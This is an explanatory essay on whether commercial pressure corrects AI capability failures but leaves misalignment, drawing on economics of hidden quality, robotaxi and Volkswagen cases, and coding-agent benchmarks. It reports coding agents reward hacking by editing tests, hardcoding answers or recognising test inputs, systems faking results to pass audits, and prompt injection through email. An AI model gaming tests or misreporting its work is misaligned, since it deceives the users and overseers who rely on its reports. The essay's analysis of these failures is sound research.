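# Does commercial pressure fix AI capability failures but leave misalignment in place?

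## What does the argument say?

Companies that sell AI systems lose customers when their products do not work, so they have a reason to fix them. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent harm from AI systems, argue that this reason is strong when a system lacks skill and weak when it pursues the wrong aim. If a system lacks the skill for a task, its customers notice and its developer improves it. If it has the skill but pursues the wrong aim, customers may not notice, or may even like the result. People who accept this reasoning conclude that charities, governments and independent researchers can leave incompetence to the companies and should focus on wrong aims.

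Suppose a firm asks a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software with little supervision, to repair a program until it passes a set of automatic tests. If the agent cannot find the fault and hands the program back with some tests still failing, that is a *capability failure*, meaning that the system tries to do what its user wanted but lacks the skill or knowledge to do it. If the agent instead rewrites the tests so that the broken program passes and reports that the job is done, that is *misalignment*, meaning that the system has the skill but pursues something other than what its developer or user intended. The skill in question may be modest, since even an agent that cannot repair the program can leave the tests alone and report that it failed.

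*Commercial pressure* is the effect that customers, competitors, investors and reputation have on a developer, without any special legal duty. It affects the two agents very differently. The firm that gets its program back with three failing tests complains or tries a rival's agent, while the firm that sees every test pass pays and gives the agent more work.

Real agents do cheat in this way. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested agents on programming problems in an environment that made cheating easy, where they could write the expected answers straight into their programs or edit the test files. The researchers saw OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code cheat explicitly, and they classed some behaviour by both of these and by Google's Gemini CLI as misaligned. Scoring well on a training or test measure without doing the task that the measure stands for is usually called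 *reward hacking*. The experiment shows that commercial agents will sometimes cheat when they easily can, but it does not give a rate for ordinary use.

### The premises

The argument also depends on a distinction between visible and hidden failures. A *visible failure* is one that the people who pay for or test the system can notice with reasonable effort and expense. A *hidden failure* is one they cannot notice, or notice only long after the purchase.

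1. Buyers see incompetence: capability failures are mostly visible failures.
2. Developers can repair the failures that buyers see, and commercial pressure makes them do so.
3. Misalignment can go unseen, because a system with the wrong aim may still produce results that satisfy the buyer.
4. Misalignment may grow worse as systems become more capable, because a more capable system has more ways to satisfy a measure without doing the task.
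5. Therefore effort from outside the market should go to misalignment.

Each step of the argument can fail independently, with different consequences. Buyers may miss incompetence. For example, an honest agent that misunderstands leap years will write a payroll program that works until the end of February. If much incompetence is like this, commercial pressure won't fix it either, and the argument's conclusion is too narrow. Developers may also see a fault but not know how to fix it, so complaints would achieve little. Misalignment may be easy to see. A rewritten test file shows up in the record of changes that programmers normally review, and Gabor and colleagues found that a language model acting as a judge was highly effective at spotting reward hacking in unambiguous cases. If most misalignment is this easy to catch, customers will object to it like any other defect, and optimists say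 they already have. Misalignment might also shrink as systems improve. Commercial pressure would then still not fix hidden faults, but the problem would be less urgent.

The conclusion also depends on an assumption missing from the four steps before it, that outside effort will accomplish something the developers' own staff would not, or would not in time. A reader could accept that misalignment is hidden and growing and still doubt that a charity's money changes the outcome.

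Much of the difficulty comes from running two divisions together. One separates lack of skill from wrong aim, and the other separates what buyers can see from what they cannot. The argument works to the extent that the two coincide, and nothing in the definitions guarantees it. A coding agent can produce all four combinations:

| | Visible to the buyer | Hidden from the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Capability failure | The agent gives up with tests still failing | The agent writes honest code that breaks on a rare input |
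| Misalignment | The agent edits the tests and a reviewer sees the edit | The agent writes code that recognises the test inputs, and nobody reads it |

The argument is about the top left and bottom right boxes of this table. How many real failures fall in the other two is an empirical question.

### Motivation and competence

The distinction between aim and skill owes much to *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, an April 2018 essay by Paul Christiano, who was then working on alignment at OpenAI. Christiano called an AI system aligned with its operator, H, when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do", a property he later named *intent alignment*. He compared such a system to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to help but may misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect or be wrong about what the employer likes. An assistant who buys apples in the belief that the employer wants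 them, when the employer prefers oranges, is aligned but mistaken. Teaching the assistant more about the employer makes for a better assistant but, on Christiano's definition, not a more aligned one.

Christiano kept the definition narrow because a broader one would include many problems that he thought much less urgent and that probably needed quite different techniques. He also admitted that the definition was extremely imprecise. It is unclear what "trying" means for a machine, and equating a system's motive with the objective that its developers trained it on seems wrong. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but that does not make reproductive fitness their aim. He thought "what H wants" was even harder to define. The definition also refers to a single operator, whereas a commercial system has a developer and a user whose wishes can differ, and a product can serve one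 at the other's expense.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, restated the idea in a comment on the essay. Researchers had often divided the work into defining the behaviour they wanted and then finding a way to get it. Shah read Christiano as dividing it instead into motivation (building a system that is trying to do what people want) and competence (making that system able to do it). He thought this placed the major, urgent difficulty in motivation, because a well-motivated system could still make mistakes but was much less likely to cause something like human extinction. Humans also seem to manage motivation already, since people can sincerely try to help each other even though nobody can work out the best possible behaviour for another person's goals. He also expected errors to do less damage under this division, because a slight lack of competence probably leads to small problems,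 while a slightly wrong definition of the goal can lead to very bad outcomes under strong optimisation. Shah considered it a drawback that the scheme was informal.

Christiano's essay and Shah's reasons don't involve customers or competitors. Both men rank motivation first because of the harm that bad motives could do, not because the market would neglect it. A fault in an airliner can kill hundreds of people and still get close commercial attention, because crashes are impossible to overlook. So even if motivation is the dangerous part, it takes a further argument to show that companies will neglect it.

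Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on the long-term risks of AI, accepted the split between motivation and competence as a way to break up a large problem, but he disagreed that it separated urgent problems from less urgent ones. Some problems he considered crucial fell under competence, such as helping people to understand their own values better and defending those values against manipulation by other AI systems. He thought a well-meaning system could itself corrupt people's values, either by offering them new pleasures as hard to resist as a stronger form of social media or by sincerely trying to help and producing moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Dai considered the risk of catastrophe from such systems comparable to the risk from badly motivated ones. Christiano guessed that work on the corruption of values was perhaps ten times less cost-effective than work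 on motivation.

Christiano conceded that it was bad to use a definition to raise or lower the priority of research by implication, and said he should not have written the sentence about less urgent problems. He still believed that motivation came first, but now defended this as a quantitative judgement that depended on the facts. He also promised to soften the essay, then decided that its wording was roughly what he meant, and the sentence is still there. His concession affects every argument that relies on the split, because if a definition cannot settle which problems deserve effort, someone who wants to leave competence to the companies has to show, for each kind of failure, that the companies will deal with it.

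### The exchange of 2021

The claim about markets came up three years later, in a discussion between Christiano and Andrew Critch, a researcher who had rated areas of AI research by how neglected they were a few months earlier. On 31 March 2021 Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, which tells a story about companies that hand their management to AI systems. The most automated companies win, trade more and more with each other, and eventually form a self-sustaining network of production that people can no longer stop. Christiano thought the machines in the story were misaligned. Critch thought the main failure was in bargaining between companies. He thought an additional researcher should work on cooperation, because he expected the structure of the industry to keep trillion-dollar technology companies trying to make their systems do what they wanted. He would change his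 mind if they stopped trying.

Christiano replied that the companies in the story were trying and failing. He wrote that people would eventually work on the problem, but few were doing so at the time, so each additional researcher made a large proportional difference. Early work is valuable because a field is hard to expand quickly, and AI might progress too fast for solutions to arrive just in time. He added that, for many uses, people would be reasonably happy with misaligned systems that appeared to do a good job, kept the board content and passed the best audits humans could understand. Commercial incentives might therefore not be enough to reach safe levels of alignment.

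Only the last of these points is the argument described above. The others concern timing and would hold even if customers could see every fault. The objection that customers do notice misalignment therefore answers only one of Christiano's reasons.

The two men also agreed on more than it first appears. Critch denied that he wanted alignment researchers to leave the field, and said technology companies still needed them. He expected a company to deploy a system once it was reliable enough, which he thought would by default mean reliable enough to protect the company's competitive position, a lower standard than humanity as a whole would need. So both men expected commercial pressure to raise alignment to the level that satisfies whoever is paying. They disagreed about what an extra researcher should do next, and did not resolve it.

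Later in 2021 Christiano described the mechanism more fully in an interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk. He compared a misaligned system to an employee who cares only about good performance reviews. The employee can do a lot of useful work, because that is usually the best way to get a good review, but now and then fakes some numbers. The employer finds out a week later and starts to judge the work over a month, so fakery that would be discovered within the month no longer earns a good review. This is a real improvement, but the employee still cares only about the review. Christiano worried that such fixes would always work on the failures already seen, and that the remaining failures would always unfold over a longer time or be more elaborate than any seen before. Similarly, if the developer of the coding agent blocks edits to the test files, an agent that still aims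 to pass tests could write the expected answers into the program.

Christiano told Filan that he was unconvinced by arguments that misalignment would be completely unobservable, since some misaligned systems would probably cheat in mundane ways that people could catch and study. He worried more that people would fix these cases and consider the problem solved. This makes the third premise easier to defend, because it requires only that some misalignment stay hidden after developers fix what they can see.

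### Why the label matters

Describing an AI failure as incompetence implies that the market can fix it. Buyers who accept that label will wait for the next version, and regulators who accept it will see little need to act, so developers have a reason to prefer it. This is a problem because it is often hard to tell whether a failure comes from incompetence or misalignment.

*SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, illustrates how hard it is to tell misalignment from a lack of capability. Each task has a written specification and two sets of tests. The agent can see the first set, which checks features one at a time, but not the second, which combines the same features as a real user would. Every leading agent passes nearly all the visible tests. They do worse on the hidden tests, and the gap grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the code. *SpecBench*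 treats the gap as a measure of reward hacking, on the ground that an agent that followed the specification could pass both sets. But an honest agent that was bad at making features work together would also leave a gap, and the finding that smaller models have larger gaps fits that explanation at least as well.

Whether the cause is reward hacking or lack of skill, the buyer sees that every test passed. Nobody complains, at least until the program is in use, so until then there is no commercial pressure to fix the gap. Calling the gap a capability failure would suggest that the market will fix it, but that depends on whether buyers can see it.

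Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, sorts problems by whether company leaders and policymakers can easily recognise them, without distinguishing them by motive. Leaders and policymakers are unlikely to release a system while the problems obvious to them look unsolved, but they may release it despite problems that are obscure to them. Dai concludes that work on the obvious problems can be useless or harmful, because solving them brings the release forward while the obscure ones remain. He also gives a reply, which he attributes to Christiano, that work on visible problems, such as the alignment of present models, may be a necessary step towards solving the harder ones that nobody can yet see clearly.

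A reader of Dai's post doubted the assumption that leaders hold back when they see a problem. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, publicly called itself "MechaHitler", and about a week later the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI. The failure was highly visible, and xAI still got the contract. A single contract proves little, though, and the Pentagon may have judged that the fault did not matter for its own uses.

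## When does a market correct a faulty product?

Customers can punish a company only for faults they know about, so whether a market corrects a faulty product depends heavily on when buyers can judge it. Nelson (1974), in *Advertising as Information*, uses the term "search quality" for anything a buyer can check before paying, such as the style of a dress. The taste of a brand of canned tuna is an "experience quality", because buyers learn it only by eating the tuna. A seller gains little by lying about the dress, since the customer will look at it before paying. A lie about the tuna can win a first sale, after which the customer's main power is to refuse to buy that brand again.

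Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added the *credence good*, a product whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Repairs and medical treatment are the usual examples, because the expert who sells the work also tells the customer how much is necessary. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, observe that customers still worry after paying, because the work may have been unnecessary or never done. Winand Emons gives examples in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*. Brake shoes changed too early work just as well as those changed on time. A bad result proves little either, since a wisdom tooth can start to hurt even though it was healthy at the last check-up. The customer also cannot tell from the repaired car whether a mechanic misjudged the brakes or lied about them.

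A single product can have all these kinds of qualities. A firm can use a free trial to find out how quickly a coding agent works, and can learn whether the finished program runs by running it. But honest code that breaks on a rare input and code that recognises the tests, the two hidden failures in the earlier table, are both credence qualities to a manager who does not read code.

### When sellers know more than buyers

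In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) showed that trade can collapse when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. In one of his examples, the quality of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Each owner values a car at exactly its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times that. If everyone could see the quality, owners and buyers could agree on a price for any car. But suppose buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. At a price of 1, owners keep any car worth more than 1 to them, so the average car on sale has a quality of 0.5. It is worth only 0.75 to buyers, so they won't pay 1 for it. Lowering the price doesn't help, because owners then withdraw the best remaining cars. At any price p, the average car on sale is worth only three quarters of p to buyers, so nobody trades.

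Most real markets do not collapse like this, for reasons Akerlof gave. Sellers offer guarantees, which move the risk from the buyer to the seller. Brand names let a disappointed customer retaliate by buying elsewhere, and licences keep out some of the unqualified. He also described a milder effect that can occur without a collapse. When buyers judge a whole group of sellers by its average, the reward for good quality goes mostly to the group and not to the seller who paid for it. A developer that spends money removing a fault buyers cannot see is in this position, because it bears the whole cost and cannot charge more for the result.

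### Reputation as a bond

A brand name keeps a company honest only if the company has something to lose. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when the fear of losing customers is enough to keep a seller honest without help from courts. They chose favourable conditions, assuming that if a firm cheats one customer, every customer knows by the next period and nobody buys from that firm again.

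Even then, firms cheat if they charge the ordinary competitive price. That price only covers their costs, so they lose nothing by selling one batch of bad goods and leaving. They keep their promises only if the price is high enough to give them a continuing profit worth more than the one-time gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler compared the extra amount customers pay to "protection money". Competition then leads firms to spend the extra profit on things that would be worthless if they lost their customers' trust, such as a well-known logo or an expensive sign, so this spending works like collateral.

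They also noticed that if everyone knows when a firm will close, no premium can keep it honest in its final period, because it has no later sales to lose. Customers who foresee this will not pay extra for quality in that period, so the firm has no future premium to lose by cheating in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. The arrangement can still work if customers know that the firm will close some day but not when.

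A short calculation shows how much a firm's incentive to fix a fault depends on the chance that customers discover it. The calculation is a simplification that keeps Klein and Leffler's central idea but holds the firm's sales constant and allows a fault to go unnoticed. The numbers are only illustrative. Suppose a firm earns a margin m in each period in which customers trust it, and saves c in each period in which it leaves a fault in its product. Customers discover the fault with probability q per period, and once they do, the firm earns nothing from the next period on. Money that arrives one period later is worth a fraction d of the same money today.

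The future margin at risk is dm + d²m + d³m and so on, which adds up to dm/(1 − d). Leaving the fault in for one more period gains the firm c and costs it, on average, q times that sum. Repair therefore pays when

q ≥ c(1 − d) / (dm)

With m = 10, c = 5 and d = 0.9, the future margin is worth 90, so the threshold is 5/90, or about 5.6%. A firm that could increase its profit by 50% by leaving the fault in should still repair it if customers' chance of finding out each period is above that threshold. The threshold is the same for a firm that plans to leave the fault in permanently, since it faces the same choice every period.

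That seems encouraging, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions. For a firm that values next period's money at half of today's (d = 0.5), repair is profitable only if the chance of detection is above 50%. If the repair is a one-time expense, the threshold falls to about 0.6%, because a firm that skips it saves the money once but runs the risk in every later period. Repairs to AI systems probably fall between one-time and recurring expenses, since a developer can reuse some of its methods but has to train and test each new model.

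The probability q also covers several events, since someone has to notice the harm, trace it to the product, and tell other buyers. If each step has a one-in-three chance of happening, q is about 3.7%, which is below the threshold. The second step, *attribution*, also has to be accurate. If customers often blame innocent firms, a firm that repairs its product may lose its reputation anyway, so it has less reason to make the repair.

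### Three ways correction fails

The calculation assumes that every customer leaves when the fault comes to light. If only a share s of them leave, the product of q and s has to reach 5.6% for the firm to fix the fault. A firm that would lose fewer than one customer in eighteen will not fix it even if discovery is certain.

A market can fail to correct a fault because nobody sees it, which makes q close to zero. The argument about misalignment is mostly about hidden failures of this kind, and the mechanic's brake shoes are another example.

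A market can fail to correct a fault because buyers see it and like it. Some users of a social media feed know that it keeps them up at night and return to it the next evening. Here s is close to zero, and may even be negative, because removing the fault would lose customers. The company doesn't need to hide the fault, and a competitor that removes it will do worse.

A market can also fail to correct a faulty product when the harm falls on people who neither buy nor sell it. Economists call this harm an *externality*. For example, a factory's customers rarely live near it, and most will keep buying even if they know about its smoke.

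Each of these needs a different remedy. Publishing test results would raise q, which would help with a fault that nobody sees but do much less about one that buyers enjoy. When a fault harms people other than the buyer, publicity helps mainly if customers care about those people or if it leads someone with legal power to act. A product can fail in several of these ways at once, and then fixing one may change little.

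### Robotaxis and social media

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor present evidence from AI products in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They argue that AI will spread slowly and that existing institutions can manage most of its risks. They expect market forces to give companies an adequate reason to prevent accidents in many cases, with regulation filling the gaps. Companies in many industries, including American garment factories, meatpacking and steamboats, have let safety decline under competition because consumers could not judge safety and companies could pass the costs of poor safety to others. In their account, these declines ended when regulation made the companies bear the costs.

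Narayanan and Kapoor compare four companies that worked on self-driving cars. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, reportedly had a strong safety culture. It expanded cautiously, published safety information voluntarily and had the best safety record of the four. Cruise, owned mostly by General Motors, expanded more aggressively and had worse results. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax about safety, and critics have often accused Tesla of using its customers as test drivers. Commercial success followed roughly the same order. Waymo leads, Cruise closed, and Uber had to sell its unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety caused much of this difference, though they leave Tesla's outcome open.

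Social media turned out differently. Its feed algorithms are also a kind of AI, and people blame them for many social problems. Even so, the companies arguably gave safety too little weight, and competition made matters worse, as TikTok's success pushed its rivals to rely more heavily on recommendations. Narayanan and Kapoor explain the difference mainly by how easily harm can be traced. A crash involves a known vehicle at a known place, so the company's reputation suffers at once, while harm from a feed is extremely hard to trace and the research on it remains contested. They add that society has had more than a century to develop expectations about safe transport, and that in the early decades of the car few people thought manufacturers were responsible for safety.

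Four companies are a small sample, and attribution is not the only difference between the two industries. Unlike a crash, a feed is something many users enjoy. Governments can also take a driverless car off the road by withdrawing its permit, but few have comparable power over a feed. The comparison cannot show which difference mattered most.

In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco, and a Cruise robotaxi then dragged her about 20 feet. According to the law professor Bryant Walker Smith's letter to three US senators, *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record* (2026), Cruise quickly showed regulators and some journalists a video to establish that the human driver had hit her first, but did not show or mention the dragging. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay $500,000.

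A crash with an identifiable car in a large city is about as easy to attribute as harm from an AI system gets. Even so, Cruise's account blamed someone else for a time. Passengers could not have corrected that account, because the person hurt was not a passenger and the recordings belonged to Cruise. About three weeks after the crash, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to operate without drivers, partly, it said, because the company had misrepresented safety information. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the loss of the licence was a big part of the reason Cruise fell behind Waymo. That is difficult to reconcile with their description of regulation's role as small but helpful, because the most important threat came from regulators, even though they wrote few detailed rules.

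Tesla's records raised a similar problem. In 2019 a driver relying on Tesla's driver assistance system went through a stop sign, killing one person and seriously injuring another. For years Tesla insisted that it did not have key data about the crash. It acknowledged having a copy on its servers only after an independent computer expert working on the resulting lawsuit recovered the data from part of the car. The case ended in a large award of damages, but Smith adds that the victims could sue only because they were not Tesla customers, whose contracts would have sent them to private arbitration.

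Safe driving is also partly a credence good. Smith says that directly establishing that an automated driving system is safe takes millions of miles of real-world experience, so a passenger learns very little from a hundred uneventful rides. He thinks the best substitute is the trustworthiness of the company, which it earns by explaining why its system is safe and supplying data that others can verify. He also doubts that even the leading company learns quickly from a rival's failure. After the Cruise crash, he assumed that every company would make its cars able to detect what was underneath them, but Waymo's cars later killed a cat and a dog in circumstances that suggested he was wrong.

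### Volkswagen's diesel engines

Volkswagen's emissions software shows how long a fault can last when all three kinds of failure occur together. From the 2009 model year, the company sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised official emissions tests and turned down the pollution controls outside them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

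Owners could not detect the gas, and they liked the cars, which were economical and pleasant to drive. The harm fell mostly on other people breathing the air. Competition for customers was also part of the cause. In its 2017 guilty plea to US criminal charges, Volkswagen admitted that the people responsible had turned to the software after concluding that they could not design a diesel engine that met the stricter American limits and still attracted enough customers.

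Volkswagen's diesel emissions fault lasted about seven years in the American market, and neither customers nor rival manufacturers exposed it. Some rivals had reasons not to look closely, and US authorities later reached settlements with Fiat Chrysler and Daimler over their own diesel emissions software. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars on real roads instead of in a laboratory. Their results, published in 2014, showed two Volkswagen models emitting many times the legal limit. California's air regulator and the US Environmental Protection Agency then pressed the company for an explanation. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and carried out a recall that did not fix the emissions. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after the regulators made clear they would not approve its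 2016 diesels without an adequate explanation.

About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to settle the main American claims, most of it to buy back cars and compensate their owners, and in the 2017 case it accepted $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. By 2020 the scandal had cost the company more than €30 billion. Governments and courts imposed most of that cost, and very little of it came from lost sales. In 2016, the first full year after the admission, Volkswagen sold more vehicles than any other carmaker. China accounted for much of the total, and Volkswagen sold hardly any diesels there, so its overall sales don't prove that the affected customers were indifferent. Governments and courts could impose these costs only because someone had paid for a test that the software did not recognise.

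Volkswagen is an easier case than misaligned AI in one respect. Its engineers wrote the software deliberately, so people inside the company knew about the fault and could have removed it. The reputation condition also assumes that a firm knows about the fault it is leaving in. An AI developer may not know that its model behaves differently under test, in which case it must decide how much to spend on checking. The same calculation applies to that spending, but a developer that finds a problem must also decide whether to tell anyone.

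## Are capability failures really seen and fixed?

Coding agents are the best case for the claim that markets fix capability failures. Programmers pay for them, companies compete hard to sell them, and a program that does not run is a visible failure. They have also improved quickly. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, gives them software tasks and estimates how long a skilled person needs for each. An agent's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated this horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in 2023), 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025). Since 2024 the horizon has doubled about every 89 days.

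These figures are rough. The range for Opus 4.5 is 170 to 729 minutes, and METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, also at METR, had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the newest abilities were getting harder to measure.

The trend also does not prove that customers caused the improvement. The horizon was already doubling about every seven months from 2019, when there was hardly any market for coding agents. Growth sped up as paid agents arrived, but developers were also using more computing power and training models on problems that a computer could check.

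### The reliability gap

A 50% success rate is a low standard for a product. On an earlier version of METR's tasks, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR fits a curve to each agent's results, and a curve of the same form through these two points would give a 90% horizon of about seven minutes. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, which would require many more tasks, all very short.

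How much this gap matters to a buyer depends on how hard the work is to check. If an automatic test shows whether a program works, the buyer can run the agent again after a failure. But rerunning helps only on some tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The buyer can still use the test to find which jobs to give to a person. Without a test, the buyer can't easily tell which of the finished work is wrong.

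Automatic tests can also overstate an agent's ability. METR found that agents' scores dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole. The result of its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat.

OpenAI's own researchers are unusually well placed customers because they use its agents daily and work alongside the people who build them. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, the agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March 2026. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautioned that staff may also have changed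 which tasks they gave the agents.

The technology writer Ramez Naam treats such data as evidence that benchmarks exaggerate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that test designers favour tasks a machine can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. Naam says OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. But success on the shorter tasks still doubled in well under a year, so his evidence counts more against the forecasts than against the claim that demand gets capability failures fixed.

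### Visible failures that persist

A *hallucination* is a plausible falsehood that a language model presents as fact. Customers have complained about hallucinations since the first popular chatbots. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), describes asking a leading model for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different wrong dates.

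Kalai and colleagues trace hallucinations to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text, which includes facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. In the second stage, developers refine the model and measure it with tests that usually give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

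The proposed remedy is to state a required confidence, t, in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9 the penalty is nine points. A model that is 80% sure would then have an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 if it answered, so it does better to say that it doesn't know, which scores zero.

The mathematics of the remedy is easy, but a company that adopts it alone may fall behind on everyone else's tests. If buyers choose models by those scores, competition rewards the guessing they complain about. This also makes hallucination difficult to classify. A model that lacks a fact has a capability failure, but a model that could signal its doubt and instead bluffs because training rewarded bluffing is closer to misalignment.

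Recent models still give buyers little warning when an answer is wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of wrong answers expressed no doubt. Answers that expressed doubt were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for the rest, so a confident tone was weak evidence of accuracy. These figures imply that about 44% of all answers were wrong, but that rate reflects the questions chosen and is not an error rate for everyday use. When questions left out information the model needed, only 27 of 471 answers pointed out the gap or stated what the model had assumed.

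*Prompt injection* has a different cause. Hostile text in a document, web page or email redirects an agent that reads it. For example, someone asks an agent to summarise their inbox, and one message contains an instruction to forward their bank statements to a stranger. The model receives the user's request and the email as one stream of text, and nothing in its design reliably separates instructions from material to read. An agent that obeys may still be trying to serve its user but be mistaken about who gave the instruction, so this is usually a capability failure.

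Developers want to fix prompt injection, because fear of such attacks makes customers reluctant to give agents access to email and payments. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that attacks on its browser agent succeeded 23.6% of the time without its new defences and 11.2% of the time with them. That November it reported a rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5, on a different test in which the attacker adapted its attempts, and said that this was still a meaningful risk. If an attacker sent the same email to a million people whose agents read it, a 1% success rate would give 10,000 victims. In December 2025 OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams, was unlikely ever to be fully solved. Commercial pressure seems to have reduced the problem, but nobody knows how to fix it completely.

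### Incompetence that buyers cannot see

People often ask for advice because they cannot judge the answer themselves, which makes much of what chatbots provide, including medical advice, a credence good. Lawyers have better protection than patients, because their opponents have a reason to look for mistakes. In 2023 two New York lawyers submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The other side could not find the cases, and the judge imposed a $5,000 fine. When Stanford researchers tested paid legal research tools in 2024, the tools gave false or unsupported answers to 17% to 33% of queries. Some of these errors were harder to catch because the answer cited a real case that did not support the claim, so a lawyer had to read the case to notice.

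The most extensive evidence on news comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. The most common problem was sources that were missing, wrong or did not support the claim, which affected 31% of answers, while 20% had significant accuracy problems. The journalists had asked the assistants to use their own organisations' reporting where possible, which may have made sourcing harder. Broadcasters also compete with chatbots for audiences, and the answers date from mid-2025.

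Sourcing aside, the journalists found significant problems in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. A reader can check the number of host countries in seconds, but checking the trade war answer requires knowledge that someone asking the question probably lacks.

In 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to five chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* found many reliable answers but also out-of-date facts that the chatbots gave as current. *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a report by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, describes one error that few readers would catch. When asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of the year, Gemini took the total up to 1 August and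 subtracted July's arrivals. The subtraction was correct, but the answer included the arrivals on 1 August.

Few people look for such errors. *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* (The Decoder) reports that 44% of people who get news from chatbots trust that news, while only 4% of all respondents in 27 countries always or often click through to the original sources. The 4% figure includes many people who do not use chatbots for news, so it understates how often users check. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that one in four ChatGPT users say they click on links. That still leaves most users without a direct way to discover that a source does not support an answer.

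Faults in software can go unnoticed for longer, as with the payroll program that misunderstands leap years. Reviewing the code can reveal them earlier, but that takes time and skill. Scientific American reports that engineers sometimes have to help colleagues who have built incomplete software with AI, and that some open-source projects have received more low-quality AI submissions, which take up their main developers' time. It also reports that junior programmers who rely too much on AI may find it harder to understand the code they produce. If so, heavy use of AI coding tools could reduce the number of people able to judge the tools' work.

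### Do buyers' own results discipline developers?

A buyer who cannot judge each piece of work might still notice whether the business does better. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on software. It combines records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with data on their use of AI, and compares developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. Saved code changes rose by a cumulative 40%, then 140%, then 180% across successive generations of tools.

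Much less of this work reached users. In September, MIT Sloan reported that the research found increases of 50% in projects and 30% in releases. Quartz (2026), citing the May working paper, reported 741% more lines of code but only 20% more releases. Demirer and colleagues found that four large app marketplaces had moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage.

They attribute the gap to human bottlenecks, and estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, is only 0.25. A standard production formula shows what so low a value means. Give AI work A and human work H equal weight, an assumption made only for illustration, and output is

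Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI work (A) rises to 2.8 times its old level and H stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even unlimited AI work would raise it by only 26%.

Part of that human work is reviewing code. A firm short of reviewers can hire more, or it can release code that nobody has read carefully, in which case failures that a reviewer would have seen stay hidden. The small increase in releases suggests that many teams have not dropped the human steps. It is little evidence of the quality of what they did release, and flat usage may only mean that people have enough apps.

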